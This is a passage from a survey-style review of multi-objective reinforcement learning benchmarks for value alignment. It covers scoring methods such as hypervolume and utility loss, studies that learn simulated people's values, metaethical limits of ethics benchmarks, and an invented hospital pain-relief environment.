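Conditioning an agent on someone's value system would take only a small change to the steering method. Mujtaba and colleagues choose each action $a$ with probability

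$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{game}}(a) + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i(a)$$

where $P_{\text{game}}$ favours actions that earn points, $P_i$ favours actions that avoid violation $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the classifiers count. The factor $1/N$ gives every violation the same weight. Suppose an agent has only two options, lying to a guard or killing him. The honesty classifier gives killing a probability of 0.9, and the killing classifier gives lying a probability of 0.9. With $\alpha = 1$ and equal weights, the agent tosses a fair coin between a lie and a murder. If the weights were 0.9 for life and 0.1 for honesty, it would lie 82% of the time.

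Mujtaba and colleagues acknowledge that real applications often need unequal weights, but leave this to future work. Their main experiments steer agents away from one violation at a time, so the published tests mostly don't measure the conflict that the games contain.

### Computing the Pareto front

No agent has come close to mapping the Pareto front of the Infocom games. According to Ammanabrolu and colleagues, a game of average difficulty like *Zork I* has around $10^{14}$ possible commands at every step, so exhaustive search is infeasible. Expert walkthroughs give only one good point per game, at full completion, so researchers can compare agents only with that point and with each other.

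MACHIAVELLI is more promising. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that a scene and a choice fully determine what comes next, and that the labels are fixed. An average game has about 4,300 scenes, roughly ten times the number of states in the firefighters environment, so an exact algorithm might find the front for points, killing and deception in a single game. But there may be many more states than scenes if earlier choices affect what is possible later. Using all 18 labels would also make the front enormous, because nearly every path through a game would be better than each of the others in some respect.

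Mujtaba and colleagues vary $\alpha$ to plot what they call Pareto fronts, but these curves show only what one method can achieve, and better policies exist. For example, the agent steered by the true labels earned more points on average and committed fewer violations than the one fully steered by classifiers. An algorithm could therefore match the plotted curve and still be far from the best possible trade-off.

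### Have the models seen the games before?

Current language models were very probably trained on material from the Infocom games, which are decades old and have public source code. Jiminy Cricket's labels and expert walkthroughs are also public, although Hendrycks and colleagues intended the labels only for evaluation.

Without the hint booklets, the best model, GPT-5, reached 37.8% of the milestones and none of the 22 models finished a game, so any memory they had of the solutions was not enough to win. Phan and colleagues also saw models lose track of their recent actions. In *Wishbringer*, most models struggled to climb back down a cliff, though they only had to reverse the directions they had just followed.

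Low progress is weaker evidence that memorization hasn't affected the Harm score. A model that hasn't memorized the solution to *Zork I* may still have learned which actions count as wrong from the published labels or from discussions of the game. It could then avoid those actions in *Zork I* but behave worse in a story it had never seen.

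## How are algorithms scored on these environments, and what have the scores shown?

A multi-objective algorithm usually finds a set of policies, because users with different priorities want different ones. Researchers compare algorithms by reducing each set to a few numbers. Two studies from 2026 used such numbers to test whether a program can learn people's values, but the people were simulated.

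### Four scores for a set of policies

The cautious firefighting protocol scores 0.83 for professionalism and 0.12 for proximity, and the risk-taking one scores 0.48 and 0.74. If these two made up the whole Pareto front, the front size (the number of undominated return vectors) would be 2.

Hypervolume is the area that the vectors cover, measured from a reference point. With the reference point at (0,0), the cautious protocol covers a rectangle of 0.83 by 0.12, and the risk-taking one adds a strip above it:

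$$0.83 \times 0.12 + 0.48 \times (0.74 - 0.12) = 0.397$$

The other two scores depend on users' weights. If a user gives professionalism a weight of $w$, the cautious protocol is worth $0.12 + 0.71w$ and the risk-taking one $0.74 - 0.26w$. These values are equal at $w \approx 0.64$, so only users who give professionalism more than about 64% of the weight prefer the cautious protocol.

Expected utility is the weighted score of the best available policy, averaged over users. Maximum utility loss is the largest shortfall that any user suffers. For a set $F$ that an algorithm found and a reference set $F^*$, it is

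$$\text{MUL}(F) = \max_{w}\Big(\max_{\mathbf{V}\in F^*} w\cdot\mathbf{V} \;-\; \max_{\mathbf{V}\in F} w\cdot\mathbf{V}\Big)$$

The table shows what happens if an algorithm misses one of the protocols. For expected utility, all weights from 0 to 1 are equally common.

| Protocols found | Front size | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 0.397 | 0.67 | 0 |
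| Cautious only | 1 | 0.100 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Risk-taking only | 1 | 0.355 | 0.61 | 0.35 |

None of these numbers shows which value is neglected. Swapping the professionalism and proximity scores leaves hypervolume at 0.397, and a single compromise protocol at (0.63, 0.63) would have the same hypervolume. Hypervolume also depends heavily on the reference point. The cautious protocol alone keeps 25% of the full hypervolume when measured from (0,0), but 69% when measured from (−1,−1), the lowest possible alignment.

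A maximum utility loss of 0.35 shows that some user is badly served, but not whether that user wanted professionalism or proximity. Expected utility can make the same loss look minor. Without the cautious protocol, expected utility falls only from 0.67 to 0.61, although utility for a user who cares only about professionalism falls from 0.83 to 0.48.

Both weighted scores also don't count compromises in a concave part of the Pareto front. The hospital robot's three policies had returns of (10,0), (4,4) and (0,10). No weights rank (4,4) first, so an algorithm that missed it would get the same weighted scores, but its hypervolume, measured from (0,0), would fall from 16 to 0.

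### A society of simulated firefighters

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues presented their paper on the value systems of societies at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in May 2026. Their algorithm is not given the rewards, so it has to use comparisons between pairs of runs to work out what each value means and how much people care about it. It then has to find a policy for each group of people with similar priorities.

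The people are simulated. Using the true rewards, envelope Q-learning (EQL), an existing MORL algorithm, had found five distinct policies for the firefighters environment and 14 for the car environment. The researchers took one value system from each policy. They then created three agents per value system in the firefighters environment (15 agents) and two per value system in the car environment (28 agents).

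Each agent compared 200 pairs of runs by its overall priorities and another 200 by each value. Half the comparisons were for training and half for testing. To vary the quality of the runs, the researchers took 80% from the agent's own preferred policy, with occasional random moves, and the rest from a policy that acts at random.

They compared four methods:

- EQL with the true rewards serves as the yardstick, since it doesn't have to learn any values.
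- SVSL learns the values and the groups from the fixed comparisons, then trains policies on the result.
- PbMORL, an earlier method, requests new comparisons during training. It needs someone who can answer for any set of weights, and it doesn't form groups, so the researchers assigned agents to weights afterwards.
- SVSL-P, the new method, starts like SVSL and then keeps asking the agents about runs from its current policies. Each agent answers only for its own priorities and its own understanding of the values.

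Two further scores measure how well a method has learned the values. Representativeness is the share of test pairs that an agent's group ranks as the agent does, averaged over the agents:

$$\text{representativeness} = 1 - \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} d_j$$

Here $J$ is the set of agents and $d_j$ is the share of agent $j$'s pairs that the group's value system ranks differently. If one agent disagrees with its group on 2% of pairs and another on 6%, representativeness is 0.96. Coherence is the same calculation for a single value, such as professionalism, so it tests the grounding instead of the weights.

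The table gives averages over ten runs with different random seeds. Hypervolume and utility loss cover only the policies for the final groups.

| Score, firefighters | SVSL | PbMORL | SVSL-P | EQL, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.968 | – |
| Coherence, professionalism | 0.860 | 0.863 | 0.967 | – |
| Coherence, proximity | 0.858 | 0.920 | 0.951 | – |
| Hypervolume | 0.00 | 31.39 | 38.83 | 40.52 |
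| Maximum utility loss | 46.65 | 1.24 | 0.17 | 0 |

SVSL predicted the agents' overall choices almost as well as PbMORL, but its policies performed very poorly. No step can score below −1 and a run lasts at most 50 steps, so a loss of 46.65 means that its firefighters were penalised on most steps, perhaps for preparing equipment that was already ready. The learned rewards ranked the recorded runs well enough but led to bad behaviour when a policy was trained to maximise them, so predicting choices accurately does not guarantee a good policy.

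### Five protocols, or one for everybody

The paper's supplement lists the rules, and the environment is small enough to work out the reference front by hand. If the fire starts at level 3, five protocols are each best for some set of weights. Together they cover a hypervolume of 40.52, which matches the published figure.

| Professionalism | Proximity | Before the last rescue, the firefighter | Best when the weight of professionalism is |
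|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 | 4.0 | prepares equipment, updates knowledge and contains the fire three times | above 0.71 |
| 7.6 | 4.5 | does the same, but ends the fire with aggressive suppression | 0.36 to 0.71 |
| 6.7 | 5.0 | prepares equipment, contains the fire twice and suppresses it once | 0.23 to 0.36 |
| 5.7 | 5.3 | prepares equipment and suppresses the fire twice | 0.08 to 0.23 |
| 4.6 | 5.4 | suppresses the fire twice without preparing | below 0.08 |

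From these figures, an algorithm that ignored everyone's priorities and gave all 15 agents the second protocol would have a hypervolume of $7.6 \times 4.5 = 34.2$ and a maximum utility loss of 0.9, for an agent who cares only about proximity. PbMORL's groups did worse than that on both scores. SVSL-P did clearly better, so its advantage in this environment is real.

Even so, on average only 47.1% of the weights that SVSL-P learned for its groups led to a policy on the reference front, compared with 40.8% for PbMORL. The small utility loss suggests that most of the misses were close. Some may not have been mistakes, because the rules allow two more undominated protocols, at (6.8, 4.6) and (5.9, 5.1), which lie in concave parts of the Pareto front and so don't belong to the reference front. But a fire service that wanted the best protocol for each group would often receive one slightly worse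 than necessary.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also found that two groups sometimes had different value systems but the same policy. They suspect that different weights in this environment often represent nearly the same preferences. The table supports this, since two people who weight professionalism at 0.4 and 0.7 want the same protocol. In SVSL-P's results, the two most similar groups disagreed on only about 5% of pairs.

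### A mixed result with the car

For the car, EQL's learned front served as the reference. Hypervolume is in units of 100,000.

| Score, car | SVSL | PbMORL | SVSL-P | EQL, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 0.771 | 0.890 | 0.908 | – |
| Coherence, achievement | 0.775 | 0.884 | 0.886 | – |
| Coherence, safety | 0.682 | 0.750 | 0.883 | – |
| Coherence, comfort | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.748 | – |
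| Hypervolume, final groups | 0.475 | 1.191 | 1.175 | 1.233 |
| Hypervolume, all candidate weights | 0.556 | 1.217 | 1.197 | 1.233 |
| Maximum utility loss, final groups | 18.56 | 1.78 | 1.52 | 0 |
| Maximum utility loss, all candidate weights | 14.76 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0 |

SVSL-P learned the meaning of safety and comfort much better than PbMORL, but the two methods' policies appear about equally good overall. PbMORL had a slightly higher hypervolume both for the final groups and for all candidate weights. SVSL-P had a lower utility loss for the final groups, while PbMORL had a lower one for all candidate weights. Three of these four differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and the fourth, PbMORL's lead in hypervolume for all candidate weights, is only slightly larger.

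PbMORL's results also show that hypervolume is a poor measure of whether a program has learned a value correctly. PbMORL ranked only 65% of pairs correctly for comfort, not far above the 50% expected from guessing if ties were rare, yet its final policies reached 97% of the reference hypervolume.

Front size could be misleading in the same way. With all its candidate weights, PbMORL found 15.6 points on average, while SVSL-P found 8.9 and the reference front had 14. PbMORL's hypervolume was less than 2% higher, so the extra points added little.

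### Recovering priorities from behaviour

In their paper on agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a program that first learns what each value means from comparisons, then learns one agent's weights on those values from what the agent does.

The comparisons in the first step record how strongly one run beats another. If $\mathcal{A}_v(\tau)$ and $\mathcal{A}_v(\tau')$ are the alignments of two runs with a value $v$, the label is

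$$y = \frac{e^{\mathcal{A}_v(\tau)}}{e^{\mathcal{A}_v(\tau)} + e^{\mathcal{A}_v(\tau')}}$$

Alignments of 4 and 3 give a strength of 0.73, and equal alignments give 0.5. The strength matters because a ranking alone doesn't show how much of one value would make up for a loss of another. The researchers used 10,000 labelled pairs per value for the firefighters and 7,000 for Roadworld, the route-choice environment based on Shanghai. The learned meanings ranked new pairs correctly at least 98.7% of the time for the firefighters, whichever weights the researchers applied, and every time for Roadworld.

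In the second step, the program starts with guessed weights and computes the policy they imply. It then compares how often that policy takes each action in each state with how often the agent does, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. For the firefighters, it recovered every weight to within 0.002.

The result is impressive, but this version of the task was easy. The program received the exact frequencies from the agents' policies, whereas an observer of real firefighters would have to estimate them from a limited number of incidents. The program also assumed the same rule for turning weights into actions that the researchers used to create the agents.

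### Is the conflict between the two values weak?

The firefighters' behaviour changed surprisingly little when their priorities changed. Moving all the weight from proximity to professionalism raised the average professionalism score per run from 4.26 to 4.89 and lowered the average proximity score from 3.51 to 2.91. These figures suggest that choosing one value over the other makes little difference.

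The small change could mean that the values barely conflict, or that the agents don't pursue them very consistently. The agents choose at random, with probabilities that favour better actions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the weighted return that the agent expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If one action is worth 1 more than another, the agent picks the better one only 73% of the time.

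For example, suppose an agent used this rule to choose between the two most extreme protocols in the societies version, which score (7.8, 4.0) and (4.6, 5.4) on professionalism and proximity. An agent that weighted only professionalism would choose the first 96% of the time. An agent that weighted only proximity would still choose the first 20% of the time, because the second scores only 1.4 higher on proximity. The two agents' average professionalism would therefore differ by 2.4, instead of the 3.2 it would be if each always chose the protocol with the higher score on its value. In the full environment, the agent makes a random choice at every step, with more actions to choose from, so the differences should shrink further.

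| Average professionalism and proximity | All weight on proximity | All weight on professionalism |
|---|---|---|
| Best protocols, societies version | (4.6, 5.4) | (7.8, 4.0) |
| Randomised agents, agents version | (4.26, 3.51) | (4.89, 2.91) |

Professionalism varies five times as much among the best protocols as among the randomised agents, and proximity more than twice as much. The randomised agents also do worse on both values than the protocol at (7.8, 4.0), whatever their weights. Random choices seem to lower their scores more than the conflict between the values does. However, the two versions have different rules, so the comparison can't show exactly how much of the difference is due to randomness.

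Softening probably explains most of this, but the conflict is also fairly mild without it. All five protocols on the reference front put the fire out before the first rescue and rescue everybody. Without discounting to reward speed, the firefighter never has to decide whether to enter a burning building unprepared. Someone who cares only about professionalism still gets 4.0 of the 5.4 available for proximity.

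### Different weights, the same routes

In Roadworld, the program reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly but often got their weights wrong. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency.

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Recovered weights | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |
| Average return with true weights | −6.80 | −8.99 | −4.82 |
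| Average return with recovered weights | −6.80 | −8.86 | −4.82 |

The small difference in comfort comes from random starting points and ties between routes. The program inferred that the driver cared somewhat about sustainability, but the driver was indifferent to it.

The cause is the overlap between saving fuel and saving time. In an extreme case, the sustainability return of every route would be $k$ times its efficiency return, and the driver's score for those two values would be

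$$w_{\text{su}}\,\mathcal{A}_{\text{su}} + w_{\text{ef}}\,\mathcal{A}_{\text{ef}} = (k\,w_{\text{su}} + w_{\text{ef}})\,\mathcal{A}_{\text{ef}}$$

We could then infer only the sum in brackets from behaviour, and infinitely many combinations of the two weights give the same sum. Roadworld's values don't overlap completely, but there are a limited number of routes to each destination, so a range of weights can lead a driver to choose the same one. More observations of the same drivers on the same map wouldn't help identify the weights.

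The recovered weights agreed with the true ones on 95.0% of random pairs of routes, many of which no sensible driver would take. The error in the weights matters when the available routes change. Suppose the city opens a road that improves the sustainability return by 1, worsens the efficiency return by 0.2 and leaves comfort unchanged. The real driver would lose $0.67 \times 0.2 = 0.13$ by taking it, and so would avoid it. A navigation system using the recovered weights would calculate a gain of $0.148 - 0.447 \times 0.2 = 0.06$ and send the driver down it.

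### Agreement with a formula

In both studies, a designer wrote the true rewards, and the simulated people applied them when they compared runs or chose actions. All the agents in an environment shared one definition of each value and combined the values with linear weights. The scores therefore measure how well a program recovers the designer's specification, not whether real firefighters or drivers would agree with it.

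Under the most professional of the five protocols, a program scores 7.8 by putting out the fire, bringing out three people, and only then updating its knowledge, while one person is still inside. This happens because the rules still penalise knowledge of the building during an evacuation. A program with perfect coherence would learn to treat this behaviour as professional conduct.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have tested a similar method on real data for one-off decisions, but not yet for sequences of actions. Their own methods would also need adapting before people could take part, because a formula supplied the exact strength of every preference in the agents study. The researchers suggest that people could rate runs on a scale instead.

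The societies study requires fewer kinds of answer than PbMORL, but it requires a great many answers. Its listed settings for the firefighters imply 400 rounds of questions, with 11 agents each comparing 300 pairs of runs per round, or about 1.3 million comparisons. Split among 15 people, that would be 88,000 comparisons each, and every comparison requires one judgement for each of the two values and one overall. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that real applications will need fewer questions.

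## What does a good multi-value benchmark need?

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues could score their programs exactly, since a formula supplied every right answer. No such formula exists for real people, and *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) concludes that nobody can develop a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. Their argument draws on metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean and whether they can be true.

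Moral dilemmas are harder to benchmark than face recognition. Someone knows whose face is in each photograph, but a moral dilemma has no answer key, and people who disagree about it have no agreed way to settle the matter. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values and value alignment instead of ethics.

### Scoring fidelity instead of goodness

Without claiming that the weights are right, benchmark designers can state a value system, such as a weight of 0.7 for privacy and 0.3 for punctuality, and measure how faithfully an agent follows it.

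A perfect fidelity score doesn't show that an agent acts ethically. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) discusses "Cake or Death", a toy problem by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. The agent can also ask a companion first, and the best policy is to ask and then do whatever the companion calls ethical. If the companion says killing is ethical, an agent that kills the three people has perfect fidelity to the stated rewards. So a fidelity score is useful only to readers who can see the value system and judge it for themselves. Anyone who lists the score on a leaderboard under "ethics" is making the claim that LaCroix and Luccioni reject.

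Grounding also lacks an answer key, since someone has to decide what counts as a breach of privacy. But this can be a question about what people think, such as whether the nurses on a ward regard an unannounced visit as a breach. Researchers can answer it with a survey, and an even split among the nurses would also be a finding.

Knoks and Slavkovik argue that an agent's behaviour can count as moral only if the environment has a reward function for morality, separate from the agent's own interests. A policy is then morally better or worse according to that function. One version of vegan Pac-Man fails this test. Its program learned from demonstrations a penalty of 0.97 for eating ghosts, but the same set of learned rewards includes points for eating dots. Because the set mixes game points with moral penalties, they see no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral.

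They prefer a vector of separate ethical rewards, as in the Multivalued Car Environment, because each entry can represent one respect in which an action is good. People reason this way too. If you break a promise to have dinner with a friend because you are saving a drowning child, you did the right thing, but you still have a reason to apologise. They object that the car environment includes achievement as a value, which belongs to self-interest. If achievement ranks above any moral value, the agent will sometimes learn to put its own goal before better conduct.

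The criterion concerns only the structure of the rewards. "Cake or Death" meets it because it has a moral reward function, even though that function can favour killing. A designer can use the criterion to keep moral values separate from ordinary goals, but not to find out whether those values are good. The reply to LaCroix and Luccioni therefore succeeds only for the modest claim that a given agent carries out a given value system, and even that claim needs support from a carefully built environment.

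### Seven requirements and how to test them

Some of these requirements come from published guidance. Others are inferences from faults in the existing environments.

1. A documented grounding that the people concerned have checked. Without one, an agent with a perfect score may have learned only a programmer's guess. To test it, ask people who didn't help to write the rewards to rank pairs of runs on one value at a time, and report how often the rewards give the same order. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, and Vishwanath and colleagues both urge researchers to state their ethical assumptions. The ranking test is an inference from the firefighters environment, whose papers report no outside check of the numbers.

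2. Values that conflict measurably and that an observer can tell apart. If they don't conflict, one policy suits everybody. Train an agent on each value alone and record how much the other values lose, then try to recover known weights from behaviour. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, ran an ordinary single-reward algorithm partly to check that their objectives were not too closely correlated. The recovery test is an inference from Roadworld, where drivers with different weights took the same routes.

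3. A known or well-estimated Pareto front, including any dents. Comparing algorithms only with each other can't show how far they all fall short. In a small environment, list every policy and confirm that linear weights miss the points in the dents. For larger ones, Teoh and colleagues pool the best results of specialist agents, each trained in a single setting. GraphAllocBench already includes dented fronts.

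4. Ways of choosing a policy other than weights. A hospital may set a minimum for safety, give it strict priority, or change its priorities in an emergency. Write down several such rules and check that they select different policies. Ghasemi and Crowley suggest minimum thresholds for each virtue. Hayes and colleagues describe a traveller who balances time and cost differently on the day of an important meeting. Knoks and Slavkovik object to any fixed ranking of moral values, because a promise that matters less than a child's life may outweigh someone's welfare in another situation.

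5. A judgement of conduct that the agent never receives. This is the safety gridworlds' hidden performance function, and it guards against gaps between the rewards and what they are supposed to represent. Write a policy by hand that earns high rewards through bad conduct, and check that the hidden judgement marks it down.

6. Varied scenarios. An agent that always trains in the same building may simply memorise it. Hold some scenarios back for testing, and make sure that the agent can observe or work out whatever the right action depends on. Teoh and colleagues apply both checks. Ghasemi and Crowley would also change the agent's incentives and partners during testing, because they regard a virtue as a habit that survives such changes.

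7. A numbered version with baseline scores. Small changes to the rules can move the front. Ask a second programmer to rebuild the environment from its documentation, then compare the two fronts. MO-Gymnasium provides the precedent for version numbers. The rebuilding test is an inference from the contradictions in the firefighters' published rules.

### How can people say what a value means?

A designer first has to choose the values. For robots that interact with people, *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) surveyed the values discussed in research since 2006, then asked two focus groups of experts in philosophy and the ethics of technology to review them and settle on a relevant set. A user study then evaluated an online tool that helps researchers identify values in a design.

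Surveys can then measure how much each value matters. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) had participants choose among randomly drawn sets of 11 ethical principles, including privacy, dignity and sustainability. Short bullet points and an icon explained each principle. Choices like these can supply weights for the values, but they can't supply a grounding for them.

In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues address the grounding itself for four principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. They discussed the meaning of these principles with three doctors from the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona over several months in 2023 and 2024.

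Beneficence and non-maleficence depend on how the patient's condition changes. If $c_i$ is a criterion such as discomfort before treatment and $c_i'$ is the same criterion afterwards, the alignment with a value $V$ has the form

$$\text{align} = G_V\Big(\sum_i g_i(c_i, c_i')\Big)$$

The function $g_i$ scores the change in one criterion, and $G_V$ turns the total into an alignment score. The simplest choice for $g_i$ is $c_i - c_i'$. If high discomfort is coded as 2 and low discomfort as 0, a treatment that takes the patient from high to low contributes 2. The doctors helped identify 13 potentially relevant criteria, including frailty, expected survival, emotional distress and independence in daily life. Lower discomfort is good but lower independence is bad, so the designer has to reverse some scales before subtracting. Otherwise, a patient's recovery of independence would count as harm.

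Autonomy works differently because it depends on duties, whatever the outcome. The doctors helped to identify three norms:

- Tell patients what will happen with and without the treatment, unless they prefer not to know.
- Respect their wishes about treatment.
- Do not coerce or persuade them to accept or reject it.

The medical team records whether each of three norms was kept (1) or broken (0), and one suggested formula takes a weighted sum of the results. This formula may be too lenient. With equal weights, treating a well-informed patient against her wishes would still score 0.67 out of 1, although the same paper says that disrespecting a patient's directives is never morally acceptable. Using the lowest of the three results instead would give a score of 0.

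Justice proved harder, because it also concerns people other than the patient. The discussions produced no clear norms for it.

The months of discussion captured the views of only three doctors, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues designed a questionnaire for many doctors and nurses. Participants judge how well invented patient cases align with each principle, and the researchers then look for the function that best fits the answers. Other hospitals could repeat the study, which would show whether autonomy means the same thing in different countries. The study was still under way when they described it, so it offers a method but no finished grounding.

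One weakness is that it asks only professionals, though the autonomy at stake is the patients'. Patients can answer such questions too. Mullet describes a Cambodian study in which 50 patients and 30 health professionals read 48 descriptions of people with HIV and rated each person's priority for free treatment. But an overall priority rating depends on both what raters think fairness means and how much it matters to them, so a benchmark designer would need separate ratings for each value.

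The best-fitting function could also hide a disagreement by averaging over it. A designer can guard against this by fitting the function on some cases, testing it on others, and reporting the results separately for doctors, nurses and patients. If the groups disagree about what autonomy means, publishing two groundings would be more honest than publishing one average.

### What happens when the environment changes?

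Most MORL environments keep the same layout and physics in every run. Teoh and colleagues built the MORL-Generalization benchmark, in which both can change. They tested eight MORL algorithms on six families of environments, although not every algorithm could run on every family. During training, the settings changed at random after each run. The researchers then evaluated the agents on a fixed set of test settings, often chosen from the extremes.

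The score compares an agent's front with a reference front for each test setting. Each objective is first rescaled so that its lowest value on the reference front becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The agent's hypervolume, measured from zero, is then divided by that of the reference front:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{HV}(\text{agent's rescaled front})}{\text{HV}(\text{rescaled reference front})}$$

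A score of 1 means the agent covers as much as the reference front. The table gives the best algorithm's score in each family, averaged over the middle half of the results.

| Environment | What changes between runs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Gravity, wind, turbulence, engine power, starting position | 0.66 |
| Hopper | Body masses, joint damping, floor friction | 0.56 |
| Humanoid | Body masses, joint damping | 0.41 |
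| Lava grid | Positions of the agent, goals and lava; importance of each goal | 0.37 |
| Half-cheetah | Body masses, floor friction | 0.28 |
| Super Mario | Which of 32 stages the agent plays | 0.07 |

Teoh and colleagues kept one Mario stage out of training, although its visual features also appeared in other stages. The agents scored close to zero on it, which suggests they had memorised sequences of moves. In one lava grid, an agent trained only on that layout took the best routes to the goals, while the agent trained on many layouts wandered until it happened to reach them.

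One likely cause is the way many algorithms store their best policies. They discard a policy if another has higher returns, even if the two were tested in different settings. Suppose one hospital robot scores (5,5) on a quiet ward and another scores (3,3) on a busy one. The algorithm keeps the first robot's policy, although that robot might have scored only (1,1) on the busy ward.

Having several policies can still help. In the hopper environment, some MORL algorithms beat an agent trained on a single reward, even when success was measured by that same reward. Leaning forward was fast on an ordinary floor, while staying upright prevented falls on a slippery one, and the MORL agents could do either. However, the researchers picked the best result for each floor after the runs, giving the single-reward agent the same number of attempts. In practice, somebody would still have to know which policy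 suits the floor.

None of the six families includes a named human value, so the results don't show how the algorithms would handle a conflict between safety and privacy. But if algorithms adapt poorly to a change in friction, there is little reason to trust that they would adapt to a different hospital ward without testing them.

### An illustration: pain relief on a hospital ward

This invented example goes through the design of a small environment in order. No clinician has checked its numbers.

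A patient is in high discomfort, and a robot has three steps before it must leave. At each step it can explain the treatments, give a tablet, give an injection or wait. The tablet lowers discomfort to medium and the injection lowers it to low. Nobody has explained the treatments to the patient yet, and she has asked to avoid injections.

The state records her discomfort, whether she is informed and which step comes next, giving 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 states. Nothing is random and there is no discounting, so listing all 64 action sequences gives the exact front.

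The two values are autonomy and beneficence. At every step, beneficence is the number of levels by which discomfort is below high. A first attempt at autonomy gives 2 points for explaining the treatments for the first time and subtracts 3 for each injection. Only two return vectors are Pareto-optimal:

| Visit | Autonomy | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet, explain, wait | 2 | 3 |
| Injection, explain, wait | −1 | 6 |

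In both visits, the robot gives the patient medicine before telling her what it does. Explaining first and then giving the tablet scores (2,2), which is worse than (2,3). The flaw is that the robot earns its points for explaining even when it is too late for the patient to decide. A hidden count of medicines given before an explanation would reveal this.

The repair is to remove the points for explaining and subtract 2 for every medicine given to an uninformed patient. The front now has four points:

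| Visit | Autonomy | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|
| Explain, tablet, wait | 0 | 2 |
| Tablet, explain, wait | −2 | 3 |
| Explain, injection, wait | −3 | 4 |
| Injection, explain, wait | −5 | 6 |

The careful visit is now on the front, but the repair has created a smaller flaw. Giving the tablet and then waiting twice also scores (−2,3), so a robot that medicates first has no reason to explain anything afterwards. Subtracting 1 more if the patient is still uninformed at the end fixes this. This second repair doesn't move the four points, so it doesn't change hypervolume or any other score calculated from the front, and only a check on the robot's conduct could reveal the difference.

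The next test is whether different rules choose different visits. With linear weights, explaining and then giving the tablet is best if autonomy has more than about 44% of the weight, and injecting at once is best below that. No linear weights select the two middle visits, because they lie in a concave part of the Pareto front, but a threshold can. For example, a hospital that treats the request about injections as binding, but accepts a late explanation when pain is severe, could require at least −2 for autonomy and then maximise beneficence. The robot would then give the tablet first and explain afterwards.

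This small front also shows a weakness in the generalisation score. After rescaling, the four points are (1,0), (0.6,0.25), (0.4,0.5) and (0,1). The first and last cover no area, so an algorithm that found only those two would score 0, even though it had the best policy for every set of linear weights. An algorithm that found only the middle two would score 1, although it couldn't serve a hospital that puts autonomy strictly first. Teoh and colleagues also offer an expected-utility version, which would give the first algorithm a perfect score under linear weights, so designers should report both versions.

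Changing the length of the visit tests whether the robot can adapt. With five steps instead of three, the same four strategies score 4, 5, 8 and 10 for beneficence, while their autonomy scores don't change. For someone who gives autonomy a weight of 0.45, the robot should explain first in the short visit but inject at once in the long one. If it can't tell how long the visit will last, no policy can be right in both cases, so the state has to include the length. If a nurse finds the switch unacceptable, a fixed weight doesn't represent her view.

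Before publishing a first version with baseline scores, the designer should check the grounding with doctors, nurses and patients on the ward. The rewards imply that giving a tablet and explaining it late respects autonomy more than explaining first and then giving an unwanted injection. If the staff or patients disagree with that ranking, the penalties of 2 and 3 need to change.

### How the existing environments compare

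The ratings below are judgements based on the published descriptions. "Partly" for grounding means that the designers documented what the values mean but reported no outside check of the scores. "Yes" means that other people checked the labels, even if they often disagreed, as they did with Jiminy Cricket's. An environment with only one moral value gets "No" for conflict between values. So do GraphAllocBench and MORL-Generalization, whose objectives conflict but don't represent named values.

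None of the environments meets all seven requirements. The text games come closest. The smart grid's only "Yes" is for the thresholds that its users can set.

| Environment | Grounding checked | Values conflict and are distinct | Front known | Choice beyond weights | Hidden judgement | Varied scenarios | Fixed version and baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
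| Public Civility Game | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Ethical Gathering Game | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Multivalued Car Environment | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Roadworld | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Smart grid | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| DeepMind's safety gridworlds | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
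| Pihlakas's food and drink suite | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| GraphAllocBench | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| MORL-Generalization | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jiminy Cricket | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MACHIAVELLI | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
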